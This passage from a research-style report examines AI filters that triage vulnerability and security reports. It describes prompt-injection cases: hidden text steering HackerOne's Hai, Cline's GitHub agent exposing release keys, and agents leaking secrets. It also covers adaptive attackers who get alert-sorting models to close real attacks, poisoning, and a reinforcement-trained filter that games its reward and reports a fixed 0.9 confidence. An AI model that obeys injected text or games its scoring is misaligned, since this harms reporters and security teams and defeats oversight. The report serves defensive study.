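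PROBE has the best results. Paina and colleagues chose retrieval cut-offs that sent the model as few pairs as possible while keeping all 217 duplicates it had confirmed in a tuning set. On pairs they had not used for tuning, retrieval lost two of 474 duplicates. They then tested the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, five times on bugs with 67 matches that experts had checked. Each time, it found 65 or 66 of the matches and accepted at most one of the roughly 400 wrong pairs that had passed retrieval. All its errors involved three pairs for which it was debatable whether one fix would resolve both bugs.

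This suggests that a current model can apply the root-cause test very well if it has the necessary facts. PROBE supplies them in a structured record for each bug, with a file name, line numbers and the surrounding code. Claude Opus 5, with access to the entire codebase, agreed with Gemini's verdicts on 98.9% of 452 pairs, and a person sided with Gemini on the other five. The rest of the code added little, probably because the records already included the relevant part. A stranger's report about an invoice page usually names no file and contains none of the shop's code, so we shouldn't expect a filter to do as well on it.

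The TianoForge test is much smaller. Its 75 reports came with no known duplicates, so Siavash and colleagues read every report that any model had flagged and confirmed two pairs. Any pair that every model missed would not appear in the results. Finding one of the two pairs is weak evidence of how many duplicates a model would miss in a larger set.

The false alarms are more informative because the models had many more chances to make them. In the simpler of two set-ups, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 raised none. In the other, the researchers also showed the models past pairs of duplicates from the project's older bug tracker, and most models raised more false alarms. GPT-4o flagged about a quarter of the non-duplicate reports. The past pairs may have biased the models towards labelling reports as duplicates.

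The three models without false flags were 96% accurate, although they missed one of the two pairs. A program that never marked anything as a duplicate would have been right about at least 71 of the 75 reports, or 95%. When duplicates are this rare, overall accuracy barely measures a model's ability to find them.

The same problem affects the figures from Zheng and colleagues, who tested whether models could tell valid HackerOne reports from invalid ones. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, but accepting every report would have been right 86% of the time, because 86% were valid. GPT-5 also rejected 9% of the valid reports, which is another way to lose a real flaw, though the study did not measure either duplicate error. When the researchers retrieved similar past reports as examples, with explanations of why reviewers had rejected the invalid ones, the share of invalid reports caught in one category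 rose from 29% to 86%, and GPT-5 accepted slightly more of the valid ones.

In tests on crash reports, accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. Al Mamun and colleagues first ranked old crashes with a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model alone, and the right group almost never came first. When GPT-4o re-ranked the results, the right group came first in 42–43% of cases and in the top five in 76–83%. Their own much smaller model, trained on past crash reports, put the right group first in 65–74% of cases. A current model would probably rank the candidates better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but it could still choose only from the 20 candidates that retrieval supplied.

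Herter and colleagues used embeddings to group over 300,000 crashes from automated tests, with no language model checking the matches. The crashes came from 50 known bugs. Purity and inverse purity measure the quality of such a grouping. Purity falls when a group mixes crashes from different bugs, which are false duplicates. Inverse purity falls when crashes from one bug end up in several groups, which are missed duplicates. Either figure alone is easy to inflate, because putting every crash in its own group gives 100% purity and putting them all in one group gives 100% inverse purity.

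Purity and inverse purity can hide rare bugs even when used together, because both count crashes and a single bug can cause most of them. In one program with eight bugs, two of the three embedding models tested put every crash into a single group. This grouping still scored 79% for purity and 100% for inverse purity, but a developer who examined one crash from the group would have missed seven of the eight bugs.

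Herter and colleagues accept some risk of this kind. When several groupings seem about equally good, their method chooses the one with the fewest groups, because a bug overlooked in a large group will probably turn up again in later rounds of testing. That is reasonable for an automated test that runs again after each fix, but a person whose report was closed as a duplicate has much less reason to send it again.

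## How could a crafted submission mislead the filter, and has this happened?

The accuracy figures so far come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the model. A programme that accepts reports from the public can't assume the same. Elastic lists six threats to its own triage system, four of which concern the machines it runs on. A submission might steal passwords and keys, break out of the test environment, install malicious software, or use the company's computers for other purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency.

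The other two are prompt injection in a report's text and a series of reports that slowly shifts the system's standards. Both could change what the system concludes. Framing isn't on the list because Elastic treats it as a bias, not an attack, but a dishonest reporter could use it on purpose.

### Three ways to sway a verdict

According to Elastic, someone might put an instruction in a report to change the severity score, get a bounty approved, make the system skip steps of the analysis or get it to reveal internal information. None of these aims involves dismissing somebody else's report. Elastic's system also analyses each report in a separate run, so the model doesn't receive an instruction from one report while analysing another.

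Nitu, at Splunk, shares this worry and is also concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. The two problems make each other worse, because when an injected instruction changes a verdict, the reviewer sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation from a tool that is usually right.

A report's framing can mislead the filter even if the report contains no instructions to the model. Elastic calls framing the biggest source of wrong triage decisions, by people as well as by models. When a report describes its finding as critical, the reader tends to start from that claim instead of assessing the severity independently. In early versions of Elastic's system, more than 30% of analyses adopted the report's language without checking it independently. Elastic then added checks for this. In its tests, a second review by the model caught inflated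 scores, misapplied rules or deference to the reporter's claimed severity in about 15% of cases.

Those figures come from ordinary reports, most of them presumably honest, so they measure how readily a model defers to a reporter, not how often a deliberate attempt to mislead it would succeed.

Elastic's examples of framing all make a flaw sound worse than it is. A programme can respond by making its filter stricter, but the filter may then reject reports of real flaws. When Elastic tested its system on its full archive of past reports, the system wrongly rejected more reports than expected of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The system had become too strict about that type of flaw without anyone manipulating it.

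The third concern is what Elastic calls data poisoning: reports crafted to gradually change which reports the system classifies as valid. This only works on a system that learns from the reports it handles. Elastic's doesn't yet, because every run starts from the same fixed rules. The concern would become more pressing if Elastic carried out its plan to have the system learn from its engineers' decisions. At Splunk, people review lessons from past reports before they are added to the tool's rules.

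A system that keeps memory between tasks is harder to protect than one that starts fresh each time, because an attacker who alters the memory can influence later decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* gives an example from outside security reporting, in which a company's purchasing agent had a limit of $10,000. Attackers altered the agent's stored memory to raise the limit to $500,000, and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article names neither the company nor the attackers, so this is weak evidence that it happened as described.

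A duplicate check like HackerOne's compares each new report with old ones, so the verdict on one person's report depends partly on what other people have sent, even if the filter never learns. Elastic's list of threats doesn't mention this. Nitu comes closer, saying that Splunk's tool must guard against missing a real vulnerability through a duplicate verdict without proof. But Nitu presents this as a mistake the tool might make, and doesn't suggest that anyone would cause it on purpose.

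### Money, concealment and access

Most people who try to mislead a filter probably want money. Ellis writes that people have always sent worthless reports to bug bounties in the hope of getting paid. AI has made reports so easy to write that senders now care much less whether they are valid. These senders want their own reports accepted or given a higher severity score, which often sets the payment. They don't want a duplicate label, which usually means no payment.

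Someone who is exploiting a flaw, or plans to, wants it to stay unfixed, so they gain if the programme dismisses a genuine report about it. They can't change what somebody else's report says, so their aim depends on their own submission affecting how the programme handles that report.

A programme is much more likely to notice the first kind of manipulation. Suppose a customer of the online shop gets its filter to rate a spelling mistake on the invoice page as a critical flaw. The filter sends the report to the top of the queue, where an engineer tries the steps and finds nothing dangerous. If the filter wrongly dismisses the report about strangers' invoices, no engineer tries the steps in that report.

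A wrong dismissal can also drive a researcher away from the programme because, as Ellis notes, the researcher learns that reporting to it isn't worth the effort. The programme then loses that researcher's future findings, which will never appear in its records.

A filter may hold keys, read private files or run commands, and some attackers may send it a report only to gain that access, whatever its verdict. The four threats to its machines that Elastic describes are of this kind, as are most of the incidents that have become public.

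### The hidden text that swayed Hai

The clearest public case involving vulnerability reports concerns Hai, HackerOne's assistant. In February 2024, the researcher Hazem Elsayad, working with Joseph Thacker (known as rez0), reported that hidden text in a submission could steer Hai. Two weeks later, on 27 February, HackerOne (2024) announced the beta version, which it described as a way for customers to interpret their reports and get advice on fixing flaws.

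People reading the report on screen couldn't see the hidden text, but the model received it with the rest of the report. Matthews (2024) explains in *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne’s GenAI* that the researchers used a mock report of a flaw that would typically rate as medium. When they asked Hai to suggest a severity, it rated the flaw critical. Its replies also included praise for Elsayad's work, arguments for a large reward and, if the conversation went on long enough, mention of possible legal action against HackerOne.

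HackerOne fixed the problem and paid the two researchers a combined $2,500. According to Croft's *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*, the company now removes the hidden characters before a report reaches Hai and has told the model to ignore text that people can't see. A retest confirmed that the fix worked.

Matthews, writing in July 2024, mentions only the new instructions as HackerOne's response and describes removing the hidden characters as a recommendation from Cyrex, the security firm that employs Elsayad. Croft wrote later, so HackerOne may have added this step in the meantime. Removing the characters is more dependable than adding instructions, because the model can't follow text it never receives but may not follow an added instruction. However, removing hidden characters doesn't stop instructions written in visible text.

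Both accounts come from companies with something to promote. Matthews is head of marketing at Cyrex, and Croft's article advertises Gray Swan's contest in attacking AI models. But the two accounts agree on the main result, and HackerOne paid for the finding.

Hai overstated the severity, which would help a reporter who wants more money. It would also draw attention to the report, which someone hiding a flaw wouldn't want. Neither account describes Hai dismissing a report or matching it with an older one. So the case shows that text in a report could control Hai's assessment, but not that anyone could use this to suppress another person's finding.

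It was also a demonstration by researchers, and neither account mentions a customer who overpaid because of it. According to HackerOne's documentation on Hai's security, a user must press a button to approve any new severity the assistant suggests, so a person could catch the error. But in the February test, that person would have seen a harmless-looking report and a firm recommendation from the platform's own assistant, with no visible sign of why it had rated the flaw so highly.

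### Cline's issue-sorting agent

The most damaging public case began with ordinary bug reports for Cline, an AI coding assistant whose source code is public. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues on GitHub, where users post bug reports and requests. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and text in the issue's title could steer it.

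The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. In *Clinejection*, written under the name adnanthekhan, he recounts reporting it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Over the next five weeks he wrote to a Cline developer, the chief executive and the company's security address, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing the keys it uses to publish its software.

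Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the company deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry from which developers install software, and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working keys. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all.

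On 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that the user hadn't asked for. The rest of the tool was unchanged, and Cline found no malicious code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident didn't affect Cline's extensions for the code editors VS Code and JetBrains.

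The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline took almost eight hours to publish a clean version. By then developers had downloaded the altered one about 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity figure quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The tool normally has around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the altered version seems to have gone to everyone who installed Cline that morning. If it had contained something harmful, the same people would have received it.

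Cline's underlying mistake was to give the agent more power than it needed to sort bug reports. The agent's GitHub permissions were limited to reading the code and writing on issues, but Cline had also let it run commands and had not fully separated it from the process that publishes new versions. Someone who controlled the agent could therefore end up controlling the company's releases. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and change files, and keeping test releases and their keys separate from the real ones.

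The intruder probably got the key through this agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the release process between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the agent the most obvious way in, but says the actual route is unclear. He had tested the weakness only on his own copy of the project. The AI Incident Database describes the agent as "reportedly exploited".

None of the accounts mentions a wrong label on an issue. If the agent had only been able to apply labels, an attacker might have made it mislabel a bug but could not have used it to reach the release keys. The incident is strong evidence of what happens when a filter has too much access, but little evidence of how easily someone could corrupt its verdicts. A report filter that can only apply labels could still dismiss a genuine vulnerability.

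### Other agents that read GitHub

Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, demonstrated attacks on similar weaknesses in three agents from much larger companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Each agent read text that other people had posted on GitHub, then exposed keys or other secrets.

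Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a fourth case. The security company Noma published a fifth in July 2026, which Levi describes in *GitLost*. The attacker needed only to post an issue in one of an organisation's public repositories (places where it stores code) to obtain data from its private ones.

| Agent | What the posted text could make it do | What followed |
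|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Reveal keys and access tokens in a public comment | $100 bounty and new guidance in the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Publish its own access key | Bounty of undisclosed size |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Follow hidden instructions and expose secrets | $500 bounty, after GitHub first dismissed the report |
| Google's Jules | Add a backdoor to code or run commands | Google had known of the weakness in its models for over a year |
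| GitHub's Agentic Workflows | Post private data in public | No confirmed use by real attackers |

Anthropic's tool, which checks proposed program changes for vulnerabilities, most resembles a report filter because its job is to make security judgements. But Guan's demonstration used it to obtain secrets and did not test whether the same weakness could make it approve dangerous code.

In the GitHub case from July, as in Cline's, the agent's access turned a misleading text into a serious breach. In *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, Cross (2026) notes that the affected agents could read repositories across the whole organisation and write comments that anyone could see. An agent with only one of these abilities could not have leaked private data in this way.

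Jules had the same type of weakness as Hai, more than a year after Elsayad's report. Embrace The Red found that Google had not stopped its Gemini models from reading hidden text as instructions, so every product built on them needed its own protection. HackerOne's removal of hidden characters protected Hai but not other companies' filters. Newer models may behave differently, but a programme would have to test its own filter to find out.

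These five cases are experiments on related systems, and none of the agents was checking vulnerability reports for duplicates. The experiments show that text from strangers can take control of agents built by leading AI companies. The studies in the next section measure how often such attempts succeed.

### Has anyone hidden a real flaw this way?

A search of public sources found no confirmed case of someone manipulating a filter into closing a genuine vulnerability report as a duplicate. The concern that this could happen is still reasonable, because researchers have repeatedly used submitted text to steer models, duplicate checks compare reports with one another, and HackerOne's agents close some reports before a person has read them.

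Genuine findings get delayed or dismissed even without manipulation. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* describes how Apple's new limits on submissions delayed the security firm Bynario in reporting dozens of vulnerabilities, including a serious one in macOS, the system that runs Mac computers. The limits were meant to control the flood of reports, and the article mentions neither a duplicate label nor an attempt to deceive anyone.

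GitHub's response to Guan is closer to a false duplicate. According to The Next Web, GitHub first dismissed the Copilot finding as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but later paid for it. The article doesn't mention a filter, so people may well have dismissed the report. The case still shows that a programme can reject a valid report as already known, and that the reporter's persistence may correct the error.

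In the third example, Khan's report to Cline went unanswered for 39 days while anyone who found the flaw could exploit it. Cline later called its response time unacceptable. A delay like this can keep a flaw open just as a manipulated filter would, so an attacker who wants that outcome may often not need to manipulate the filter at all.

That is one reason to think that deliberate false duplicates are rare. Another is that the attacker must already know about the flaw and expect somebody else to report it, and could instead exploit it quickly. HackerOne also began to expand automatic closure only in July 2026, so there have been few months in which such an attack could have happened without a person seeing the report.

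However, the public record would probably miss such attacks. Researchers who made Hai inflate a score or made an agent reveal a key could show their result and collect a bounty, but someone who had buried another person's report would have reason to keep quiet. Most outsiders never see the reports that HackerOne's customers close as duplicates. Companies don't always announce weaknesses in their AI tools either. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid Guan, but none of them published a security advisory or requested a CVE identifier for the flaws. Cline's altered release did get a public notice, the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), but it appeared two days after an intruder had used the stolen key.

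A programme that discovered a false duplicate would also struggle to work out the cause, because filters make the same mistake when everyone is honest. To prove manipulation, investigators would need the closed report, the submission that influenced the verdict, a record of what the model read, and some evidence that the sender meant to mislead it.

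## How easily are security filters misled in experiments?

The public incidents show that a stranger's text can steer a model, but not how often an attempt would work. Researchers have measured this for three related jobs: sorting security alerts, reviewing code and repairing bugs.

### A model that closes security alerts

Of these, alert sorting is the most similar to closing vulnerability reports automatically. Security software raises an alert when something on a company's systems looks like an attack. Most alerts are false alarms, so a model that can close them saves a lot of work, but nobody looks at the alerts it closes.

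In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested such a model in a simulated 200-person company based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulation included 26 kinds of attack, along with innocent activity that resembled them. Ordinary software combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. It could label the activity malicious, benign or in need of review. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or higher, the system closed the alert.

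Canale tried Gemini 4 and Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap model. Each cut false alarms by about 90%, from 33 a day to about three, but also closed many alerts about real attacks.

One attack can set off several alerts, so the size of the loss depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. The test run contained 73 attacks, and the earlier software had raised at least one alert for 39 of them. Gemini 4 left 12 of those 39 attacks (31%) with no open alerts, and flash-lite left 17 (44%), so no analyst would have seen them. The share of all 73 attacks that reached a person fell from 53% to 37% with Gemini 4 and to 30% with flash-lite.

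The models' answers cited only events that were in the alert, but their conclusions from this evidence were wrong. False alarms fell with both models, so a manager who saw only that figure would have judged both a success.

### Fixed phrases and repeated attempts

Attackers can write some of the text in a company's logs. Canale first planted fixed phrases that looked like instructions and compared the verdicts with those on the same events without the phrases. Gemini 4 closed no attack because of the phrases, even when they appeared in every field the attacker could write. Flash-lite closed one, but it also kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. About 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, so the one closure is hardly evidence of an effect.

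An adaptive attacker did much better. Canale had a second model write a text, receive only the filter's verdict, and try again if the case stayed open. The texts that succeeded worked by framing. They contained no instructions and gave an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity. The filter's instructions said to treat everything in the logs as data, but this didn't protect against false explanations, because the filter could treat an explanation as data and still be misled by it.

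Canale also measured how often the attacker succeeded when a rule let the model close an alert only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9 and the earlier software had scored the risk below 0.9.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with text that the attacker could write | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any manipulation | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Remaining attacks closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
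| After four tries | 37% | 17% |
| After eight tries | 56% | Not tested |
| With the rule | 30% after eight tries | 8% after four tries |

The 56% refers to the 27 attacks that flash-lite had not already closed by mistake, so the attacker got about 15 more closed. Adding the 19 it had already closed gives 34 of 46, or 74%. For Gemini 4, the same calculation gives about eight of 28, or 29%. The rule roughly halved the attacker's success against both models.

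The attacker was a small model with a limited budget, so a stronger one could exceed these figures. But a watchful security team could notice this trial and error, because the filter flagged the activity as malicious in more than 80% of the attempts.

### Fixed rules that decide first

Canale then built a complete system in which fixed rules decide what the model may close. Rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst, as do alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, which the model never receives. The model judges the rest, but it can close an alert only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. The system also uses better software to combine events into alerts, linking events that involve the same person, device or program.

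Canale ran it in three simulated worlds, each with its own two days of activity. The worlds contained 209 attacks, of which the earlier software detected 127. The rules sent 102 of those 127 to analysts regardless of the model, so only 25 depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

It still wrongly closed 109 (28%) of the 395 alerts that showed signs of an attack. No attack disappeared, because each had at least one alert that stayed open. This also protected the system from the adaptive attacker, who targeted seven of the attacks and got Gemini 4 to close the chosen alert in two. In both, another alert remained that the attacker couldn't influence.

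Canale compared versions of the system with and without certain parts to see which mattered. Without the limits on confidence and risk, Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks but would also have raised 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. Applying the risk rule before calling the model, instead of afterwards, avoided 19% of the calls without changing any decisions. The software that prepared the alerts made the biggest difference. In one simulated world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with the simpler software and 67% with the better software, with the same number of false alarms.

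The perfect record ended when Canale generated three new worlds after settling the design. Gemini 4 lost four of the 128 attacks that the earlier software had detected, or about 3%, compared with 31% when it judged every alert with the simpler software and no rules.

The system's rules were also much better at catching familiar attacks. Canale had tuned them on 16 of the 26 kinds of attack. In the original three worlds, the system detected 113 of 128 attacks of those kinds (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten kinds (17%). The language model did not cause these misses, because it received no alerts about those attacks. A programme that writes rules for its report filter could have the same problem with a type of flaw that nobody anticipated.

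The simulation was also an easier test than a real company would be. It recorded every event in full, and it contained about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, so most alerts pointed to actual attacks. When Canale tried the detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the software found the intruders only once at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### The same code in a different context

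In Canale's experiments, the planted text became part of the evidence. Code review allows a cleaner test because researchers can change what surrounds the code without changing the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. Their main test used 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. They also tested over 2,000 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python code.

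Shahriar and colleagues varied three kinds of context, each with a reassuring and an alarming version: the author's prestige, the result of an earlier check, and the wording of the task or of what was at stake. An earlier result can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given. They call only the third kind framing, but all three can sway a verdict without giving the model an instruction.

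The average effect was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the author's prestige. Each figure is the difference between the shares of vulnerabilities found with the alarming and reassuring versions, divided by the share found with neutral context, so it is not a success rate. For example, if a model found 60% of the vulnerabilities with neutral context, 65% with alarming context and 50% with reassuring context, the difference would be 15 points and the effect 15 / 60, or 25%.

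The averages also don't show the direction of the effect. Alarming task wording led every model to report more vulnerabilities, but the other two kinds of context sometimes had the opposite effect. GPT 5.2 found more flaws in code attributed to a senior security engineer than in the same code attributed to a beginner. This cue appeared to have almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because its changes nearly cancelled out, with its verdict moving in the expected direction on 12 vulnerable functions and in the opposite direction on 15.

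Changing the context mostly made the models more or less likely to label code as vulnerable, and not much better at recognising vulnerable code. When a change led a model to flag more real vulnerabilities, the model also flagged more harmless code, by almost exactly the same number of percentage points.

Changing the author's prestige shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that can be found only by working out what the program does, but by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code. The missing ownership check on the online shop's invoice page would probably belong to the first group, because the code looks normal unless the reader asks who is allowed to see the invoice.

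Shahriar and colleagues then simulated an attack on a code-review tool. The attacker submits vulnerable code and controls the descriptions and other details that come with it, but doesn't know which model the tool uses and never sees a verdict. For each model, the researchers took only the vulnerabilities it had found with neutral context and counted how many it now labelled safe. They repeated this with two defences, both extra instructions to the model. The general one was to ignore the surrounding details. The specific one listed those details and warned that whoever submitted the code might have written them.

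| Model | Detections suppressed, no defence | With the general instruction | With the specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| Llama 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

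The much-quoted 97% is therefore the result for one older model with no defence. The five models that anyone can download did far worse than the three commercial ones, and even with the specific instruction they still called at least 39% of the earlier detections safe. The specific instruction worked well for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both instructions made the attack more successful against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A programme that adds such an instruction to its filter can't assume it will help, and the effect could change when the company switches models.

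The attack targeted a simulated tool that reviewed single functions, and it assumed that the attacker could submit code and forge its author's identity. Companies have released newer models since then, including the Gemini 4 that Canale tested. The experiment is strong evidence that context can override a model's reading of the code, but we can infer little from it about how often this would happen with a current model.

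Real vulnerability reports can have a similar effect. Elastic found that early versions of its filter adopted the reporter's language in more than 30% of analyses. This figure can't be compared with the 33.2% from the code-review study, because Elastic counted analyses that repeated the reporter's view, which may sometimes have been correct, and didn't rerun the same reports in neutral wording.

Elastic's engineers also found that as they added rules for judging reports, the model gave less weight to the existing ones, and they had to reorganise the whole set. Each new warning about misleading text may therefore weaken an older one.

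### Bug reports that mislead repair agents

A repair agent reads a bug report and writes a patch, a change to the program meant to fix the bug. Like a report filter, it takes text from strangers. But an attacker wants the repair agent to do what the report asks, whereas someone hiding a flaw from a filter wants the report dismissed.

For *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) generated 51 misleading reports about five widely used Python projects and submitted them to private copies of those projects. Some were meant to undo an earlier security fix, some to add insecure code or expose secrets, and some only to waste effort. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch for every report. Two experts judged that 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

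The researchers also tested whether filters could stop the reports before they reached the agent. The best filter was o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model given a short prompt to look for anything suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 reports (47%). None of the models built to detect prompt injection or harmful requests flagged more than five. This may be because they look for signs of an attack, and many of these reports read like ordinary bug complaints.

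Checking the finished patches helped somewhat. GitHub Copilot's automated review made security comments on 30 of the 51, but a person would still have had to read and interpret them. Together, o4-mini and Copilot caught 35.

Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, ran a much larger test. They took 150 real repair tasks and wrote five misleading versions of each bug report, one for each of five kinds of vulnerability. They tried the resulting 750 reports on an agent with three different models. An attack counted as a success only if the patch contained a working vulnerability and passed the project's own tests. On average, 51.7% of the attempts succeeded, and the models' success rates differed by less than six percentage points.

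The success rate was lower than in the smaller study partly because the definition of success was stricter. Between 75% and 82% of the patches contained the vulnerability, but about a third of those failed the tests and so did not count. However, Trad and colleagues used only reports that had already misled a different model, so reports that had not been tested first would probably succeed less than 51.7% of the time.

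They then asked four models, including one of the three they had tested in the repair agent, to judge whether each bug report was misleading. The judges were right 44.5% of the time on average when asked a simple question, and 62.3% when also given guidance on what to look for.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many honest reports the test included. The published scores fit a test with one honest report for every five misleading ones. If that was the mix, a judge that called every report misleading would have been right 83% of the time. The judges with guidance would have missed about 45% of the misleading reports but rarely called an honest one misleading, which is better than their accuracy suggests.

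Giving the judges the finished patch and the results of an automated code scan raised their average accuracy only to 65.9%, and the best model reached 76%. In 359 of the cases they missed, the judge mistook the harmful request for part of an ordinary bug fix or new feature. A programme that uses a second model to screen vulnerability reports for bad intent may have the same problem, because a dishonest report can look exactly like an honest one.

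### Filters that learn the wrong lesson

An attacker can also try to influence a filter through its training data, the examples it learns from. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to label short, artificial security alerts as malicious or benign. They then trained other copies on the same data plus 100 malicious alerts from one user, Alice, that were falsely labeled as benign. In a separate test, both of these poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice.

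The poisoning probably explains less of this than it seems to. Even when trained on correct labels, the Llama model dismissed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts and the Qwen model 71%. The poisoned models classified 82.7% of alerts correctly in the general test, but 85% of the alerts in the original data were benign. If the general test had the same mix, a program that labelled every alert benign would have scored slightly higher. The published figures therefore don't rule out that the poisoned models learned to dismiss most alerts, not just Alice's.

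Canale's experiments show that a filter can also learn to dismiss too many alerts even when its training examples are correctly labelled. A small model trained on past alerts wrongly closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack missing from its training. Canale then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives points for good answers. All six versions trained this way closed more of those alerts, between 43% and 86%.

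The scoring system may explain why. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was a false alarm and cost 1 point if it was a real attack. Sending it to a person earned 0 points for a false alarm and 0.5 for an attack. If the chance of an attack is p, the expected scores are:

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore scores higher on average than asking for help whenever p, the probability that the alert is a real attack, is below 0.4. At a probability of 35%, for example, the model would score an average of 0.3 points by closing the alert and 0.175 by asking for help. Canale presents this as a hypothesis, and a test with a penalty five times as large for closing an attack gave mixed results. But a company that rewards its filter mainly for clearing the queue would create the same kind of incentive.

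The training also undermined the fixed rule that a model may close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Every training example had stated a confidence of 0.9, so the model learned to state 0.9 every time, and the rule never stopped it from closing an alert. When Canale put the version without reinforcement learning into the complete system, it lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, whereas Gemini 4 had lost none.

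### What carries over to duplicate checks

None of these studies attacked a duplicate check, and Elastic's account doesn't describe such a test either. The studies' results can suggest where a duplicate check might be weak, but a programme can't use them to estimate how often an attempt to create a false duplicate would succeed.

The most important difference is who writes the misleading text and whose case it affects.

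| Situation | What the attacker writes | What the attacker wants | Does the attacker see the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sorting (Canale) | Text in the logs of the attacker's own activity | The filter calls the activity benign | Yes |
| Code review (Shahriar and colleagues) | Details that accompany the attacker's own code | The model calls the code safe | No |
| Bug repair (Przymus and colleagues, Trad and colleagues) | The bug report itself | The agent does what the report asks | No |
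| Hiding a flaw that somebody else reports | A separate submission | The filter closes the other person's report as a duplicate | Only on their own submission |

In the alert and code-review experiments, the misleading text comes with what the attacker wants to hide. An attacker can't add text to a stranger's vulnerability report, so the 56% and 97% success rates are a poor guide to the chance of suppressing another person's finding. They are more relevant to cases where people manipulate the verdict on their own reports.

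The attacker would also learn less from each attempt. In Canale's experiment, success rose from 22% to 56% because the attacker saw every verdict and could try again. People who submit vulnerability reports normally see only the outcomes of their own reports.

Checking for duplicates is also a different task from judging whether code is safe. Reassuring text can persuade a model that code is safe, but that doesn't make two flaws the same. The anchoring result seems more relevant, because the model always compares the new report with an older one that may already have a verdict. If the older report is marked as fixed or rejected, the model might check the new one less carefully. This is only a guess based on the code-review study, but it is a reason to withhold details the model doesn't need for the comparison, as PROBE does with similarity scores.

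Other differences could make a duplicate check easier to mislead. The models in the code-review study were given the code, and the surrounding text still changed their verdicts. A report filter often has no code and must rely on what people have written. PROBE made almost no errors when its model received precise facts about each bug, but nobody was trying to deceive it.

A report filter also lacks the redundancy that let Canale's complete system catch most attacks. There, Gemini 4 closed 28% of the alerts that showed signs of an attack, but another alert usually remained open. A vulnerability may have only one report. If several people report it, the filter may treat the later reports as duplicates of the one it wrongly closed. The error rate for single alerts is therefore a better indication of a report filter's risk than the near-perfect record for whole attacks, though neither measures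 how often a filter mistakes new reports for duplicates.

A direct test would need reports of flaws that engineers have confirmed to be genuine and new. Researchers would run these reports through a private copy of the filter twice, first with an ordinary archive of older reports and then with misleading ones added. The first run would show how many reports the filter wrongly marks as duplicates without manipulation, and the increase in the second would be the effect of the manipulation.

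## Which defences limit the damage?

A programme that uses a filter has four things to protect: the text the model reads, the model's verdict, the other reports in the queue, and the computers and keys around the model. A safeguard for one may not protect the others. This section uses Elastic's system as its worked example because Elastic has described its safeguards in more detail than the other companies.

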